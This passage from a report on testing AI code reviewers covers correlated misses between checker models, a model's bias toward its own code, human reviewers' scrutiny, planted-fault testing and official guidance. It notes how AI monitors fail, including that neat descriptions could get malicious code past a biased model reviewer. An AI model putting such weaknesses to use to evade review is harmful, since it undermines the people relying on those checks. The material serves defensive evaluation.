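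The team should report these results separately. A tester who searches for weak points doesn't produce a random sample, so the interval formula doesn't apply. Averaging the two sets would also hide the weakness. The number of drafts the tester needed before one got through is more useful, because it indicates how much work an attacker would face. If the team uses the items that got through to improve the filter, the next test needs new items.

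### Whether a second checker adds anything

Many teams have a second model check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of bad items that both checkers accept:

shared misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. Suppose one checker misses 10% of faults and the other misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of faults would get past both. At worst, the weaker checker would also miss every fault that the better one misses, and 5% would get past both.

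Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations in 15 open models. They had each model judge whether statements were true and read its verdicts from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At the miss rates above, this gives shared misses of about 2.9% and 2.2%. Choosing a different family helps a little, but both figures are several times the 0.5% a team would expect from independent checkers.

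In the experiments, the benefit was even less clear. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The individual models' accuracy mattered more. The experiments used factual statements rather than code reviews, but the results suggest considering accuracy before maker when choosing a second checker.

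Models also tend to make the same mistakes in other subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The best evidence of a shared weakness in secure coding comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested six models and found that on 56% of the tasks, none of them produced a working, secure solution.

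A model reviewing its own work has the same knowledge that led to the mistake. Sun and colleagues asked agents about bugs in their own code, but all of that code was vulnerable. Cuadron and Gupta included correct code too. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones, including some of their own, and were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones, but would have looked good on a test that contained only faulty code.

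Review can also make code worse, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

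GPT-5.5's review of Claude's solutions led to 3 new passes and 13 new failures. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's solutions led to 26 new passes and 5 new failures. On these problems, a team would have done best by letting Claude write the code and skipping the review.

Pairing models did somewhat better in an experiment with planted errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Reviewing in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, made no significant difference on its own. Anthropic's separate verifiers must also try to disprove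 each finding.

Researchers have also found that models prefer their own work when they compare solutions. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Claude's code about 64% of the time. The 11-point difference seems to come from style. When only one solution had a written description of the function, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time, and its preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers gave all the code a uniform style. A team that uses a model to choose between solutions should therefore make their style uniform first. An attacker could also exploit the preference for documented code by adding neat descriptions to malicious code.

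The planted faults can show whether two checkers' misses are independent. Suppose one checker misses six of 60 faults and the other misses three. If their misses were independent, they would share 0.3 on average, and would share two or more about 2% of the time. If the team sees two shared misses, it should assume that the second checker adds much less than its own recall suggests.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial check that needs no known answers. The tester asks each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "this function can leak another customer's orders" and "this function cannot leak another customer's orders". A model that marks both as true must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. The check can't detect when two models confidently give the same wrong answer.

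A test or a working attack is a better second check than another model. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, an agent whose work failed the hidden tests received only a message that verification had failed and one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of series that ended with everything working from 51% to 59%. Telling agents which tests had failed helped more.

### Testing the people

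If people make the final decision, the team has to test them as well as the tool. In the best-known study of developers using AI assistants, from 2022, Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was an early OpenAI model, so the result is weak evidence about the code people write with current tools.

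Newer evidence is less discouraging. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build registration, login and a personal list of links for a website. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. All of them knew that security mattered. The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

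The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that Gemini helped or harmed security overall. About 19% of the Gemini users stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of the others. But about 95% of solutions in every group let other websites send requests in a logged-in user's name.

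Developers' confidence in their security skills did not predict their scores, and neither did previous security experience. Programming experience was a modest predictor. A team therefore can't choose reviewers for an agent's code by asking who feels qualified. The participants used a chat assistant and adopted a little over half of its suggestions, so people who hand whole tasks to an agent may behave differently.

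Reviewers seem to treat AI code with some suspicion. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they described checking both in much the same way. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the passages labelled as AI-written for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped anyone find faults.

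On GitHub, many AI-written changes get no recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, AI alone reviewed 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Those figures partly reflect how the projects review all code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human requests. Many of the other comments may have been superficial too, because Duma and colleagues counted a short "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

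None of these studies can show how many vulnerabilities a team's own reviewers would miss. The team can measure this by planting faults in some of the changes they review, using a copy of the project or a block on release so that no fault reaches customers. Reviewers should know that the team does this, but not when. Changes with planted faults should arrive at the normal pace, since *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that people examine requests less carefully when they have to approve many. If reviewers catch a smaller share of the planted faults on busy days, sending each reviewer fewer changes may help more than another warning label.

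The team should also test the tool and the human reviewer together. A reviewer who sees that an agent has approved a change may read it less closely, and so be more likely to miss the flaws the agent missed. The team can check for this by showing the agent's verdict to some reviewers and hiding it from others.

### How much to hand over, and when to test again

A team can use the measured recall to estimate how many faults will get through. Suppose the shop's developers expect 40 vulnerable changes a year, and a reviewing agent has found 57 of 60 similar planted faults. At the lower end of the confidence interval for recall, about six of the 40 would pass. That may be acceptable for pages that handle no customer data, but not for the login page or the payment system. The team could let the agent approve changes to the first group and require a security test and a human reviewer for the second.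 At first, the team should run the agent alongside the existing review process and compare their decisions.

The estimate applies only to the tool that the team tested. A new model version can perform very differently. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the series, while Opus 5.5, released four months later, completed 67%. The team should test again after any change to the model, its instructions or the program around it. A team that rents a model should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, because the provider may otherwise replace the model without changing its name.

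An upgrade can improve a tool's average performance but lose an ability the team relies on, so the team should test both versions on the same planted faults. Suppose the old version found 57 of 60 and the new one finds 54, because it catches two that the old one missed and misses five that the old one caught. Only those seven faults distinguish the versions. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time, so the lower total is weak evidence of a decline. But if all five newly missed faults involve permission checks, the team should plant more faults of that kind and test again before it upgrades.

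A data filter needs a new test when its data changes. A small labelled sample might have shown Nvidia beforehand that its filters misjudged some translated pages. The team should also retest a tool when a new attack is published or when the tool misses a real fault. It can add that fault and some variants to the planted set. It should keep the set private and replace items regularly, or later models may learn the answers.

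Retesting the tool is separate from scanning the code again. Anthropic advises repeating a scan periodically and whenever the code changes meaningfully, even if the tool is the same.

### What official guidance leaves open

The main government guidance on training data is from May 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the US National Security Agency published it with two other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually becomes different from its training data. The agencies recommend digital signatures and records of where data came from. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, they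 also recommend using anomaly detectors and comparing the predictions of several models.

The advice to use signatures and hashes is good because anyone can verify them, although they show only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed. The advice on detection is harder to apply. In a table in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the agencies call for testing and validation throughout a system's life, but that doesn't establish what recall an anomaly detector needs or how to measure it against an attacker who adapts. Comparing several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

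The American standards agency NIST published a secure development profile for AI, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. In it, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) treat human-written and AI-generated code alike, because they assume that developers should evaluate all code for vulnerabilities before using it. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a review by another language model counts as an evaluation. The profile covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not operating the finished system, which is when a provider's update might change a tool's recall.

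NIST calls the profile a starting point and "not a checklist", and expects each organisation to weigh its own risks and costs. That flexibility is reasonable, since a game and a hospital database need different standards. NIST also suggests that buyers and suppliers agree in writing who is responsible for each practice. The agreement could require the supplier to announce model changes early enough for the buyer to test the tool again. Advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is no more specific. It recommends human oversight for the most critical work and warns against using AI where a task requires perfect accuracy, but it sets no acceptable error rate.

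A team therefore has to write its own standard, preferably before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to lower it. For the shop, the standard might let the reviewing agent approve layout changes on its own if it finds at least 57 of 60 planted faults and wrongly rejects no more than 5% of sound changes. The standard could also name the person who can withdraw that permission, and require that the permission end automatically when the model changes.
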